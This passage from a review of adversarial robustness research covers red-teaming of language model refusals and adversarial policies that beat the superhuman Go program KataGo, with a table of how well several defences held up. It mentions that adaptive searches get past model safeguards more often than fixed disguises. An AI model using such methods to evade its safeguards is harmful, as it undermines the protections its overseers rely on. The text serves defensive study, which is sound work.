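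### Language models that write answers

Size seemed to help more in models that write answers instead of choosing a class. Howe and colleagues tested whether versions of Qwen2.5 would keep refusing harmful requests, and found that the larger versions were consistently harder to attack. They think the likely reason is the safety training these versions had received, so the result does not isolate the effect of size.

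*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that fixed disguises of a request almost never got past the safeguards of these more recent models, while searches that adapted to the models' replies succeeded more often. It also reports that robustness both rose and fell between releases. These results resemble the image findings only in that a search against the model finds failures that changes chosen in advance miss. People design fixed disguises deliberately, so they are not random noise, and getting past a safeguard is a different failure from misclassifying an input whose label has not changed.

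More computation at answer time may also help. Howe and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zaremba and colleagues suggesting that it reliably makes language models more robust. Go programs allow a more extreme test, because they can examine millions of positions before choosing a move.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to defeat it. The opponent could evaluate any position with KataGo's network but could not compute gradients through it. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

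The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, yet it lost to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. For most of each game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

Wang and colleagues also tested opponents that followed simple rules, including one that played random legal moves. An early KataGo network that chose moves without looking ahead lost every game to random play, apparently because it ended games too soon under the scoring rules it used. None of the simple opponents did well against the latest network once it examined at least four positions per move. KataGo had become superhuman on average and robust to random opponents, but it still lost to an opponent trained against it. Of the cases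 outside image classification, this one most closely matches the contrast between average performance, random changes and the worst case.

KataGo lost less often when it looked further ahead, but the opponent still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

The geometry of image perturbations does not apply to Go, because the adversary plays a whole game rather than making a small change to a natural input in a direction that random noise misses. People can also understand the weakness. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

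Lan and colleagues stayed closer to the usual definition of an adversarial example. They added two stones to a position, choosing stones that did not affect the outcome according to a stronger search, and looked for cases where the program then made an obvious mistake. They found at least one such pair of stones in 58% of games when KataGo ran 50 simulations per move, but this figure does not measure how often a random pair would cause a mistake. Amateur players confirmed the mistake in 90% of the examples they checked.

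Wang and colleagues object that such positions are unrealistic because the recorded moves imply that KataGo itself chose to play a pointless stone. Their own opponent plays ordinary games using only legal moves, so its wins are harder to dismiss.

### Attempts to repair the Go programs

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions that contained the ring trap. The retrained program defended well against the original opponent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new opponents against this defence and two others. The second defence was nine rounds of adversarial training, in which the program and its attacker took turns to improve. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness.

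| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known traps, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on known traps, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on known traps, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

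The defences faced different opponents, so the rows cannot be used to rank them. The opponent in the first row found a new trick that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones, and it needed only 6% as much training computation as the program it beat. Most of the others used variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the programs did not generalise well from one to another.

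The defences did make attacks harder. The opponent that won 81% of games against the nine-round program won only 4% when that program examined 4,096 positions per move. Winning 42% at the highest setting took a different opponent, trained with 26% as much computation as the program.

As with images, training against known attacks protected best against those attacks. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed opponent took little computation, but finding new opponents took 18 times as much as learning to beat them. They propose faster and more varied searches for attacks, so that a program can train against many more of them.
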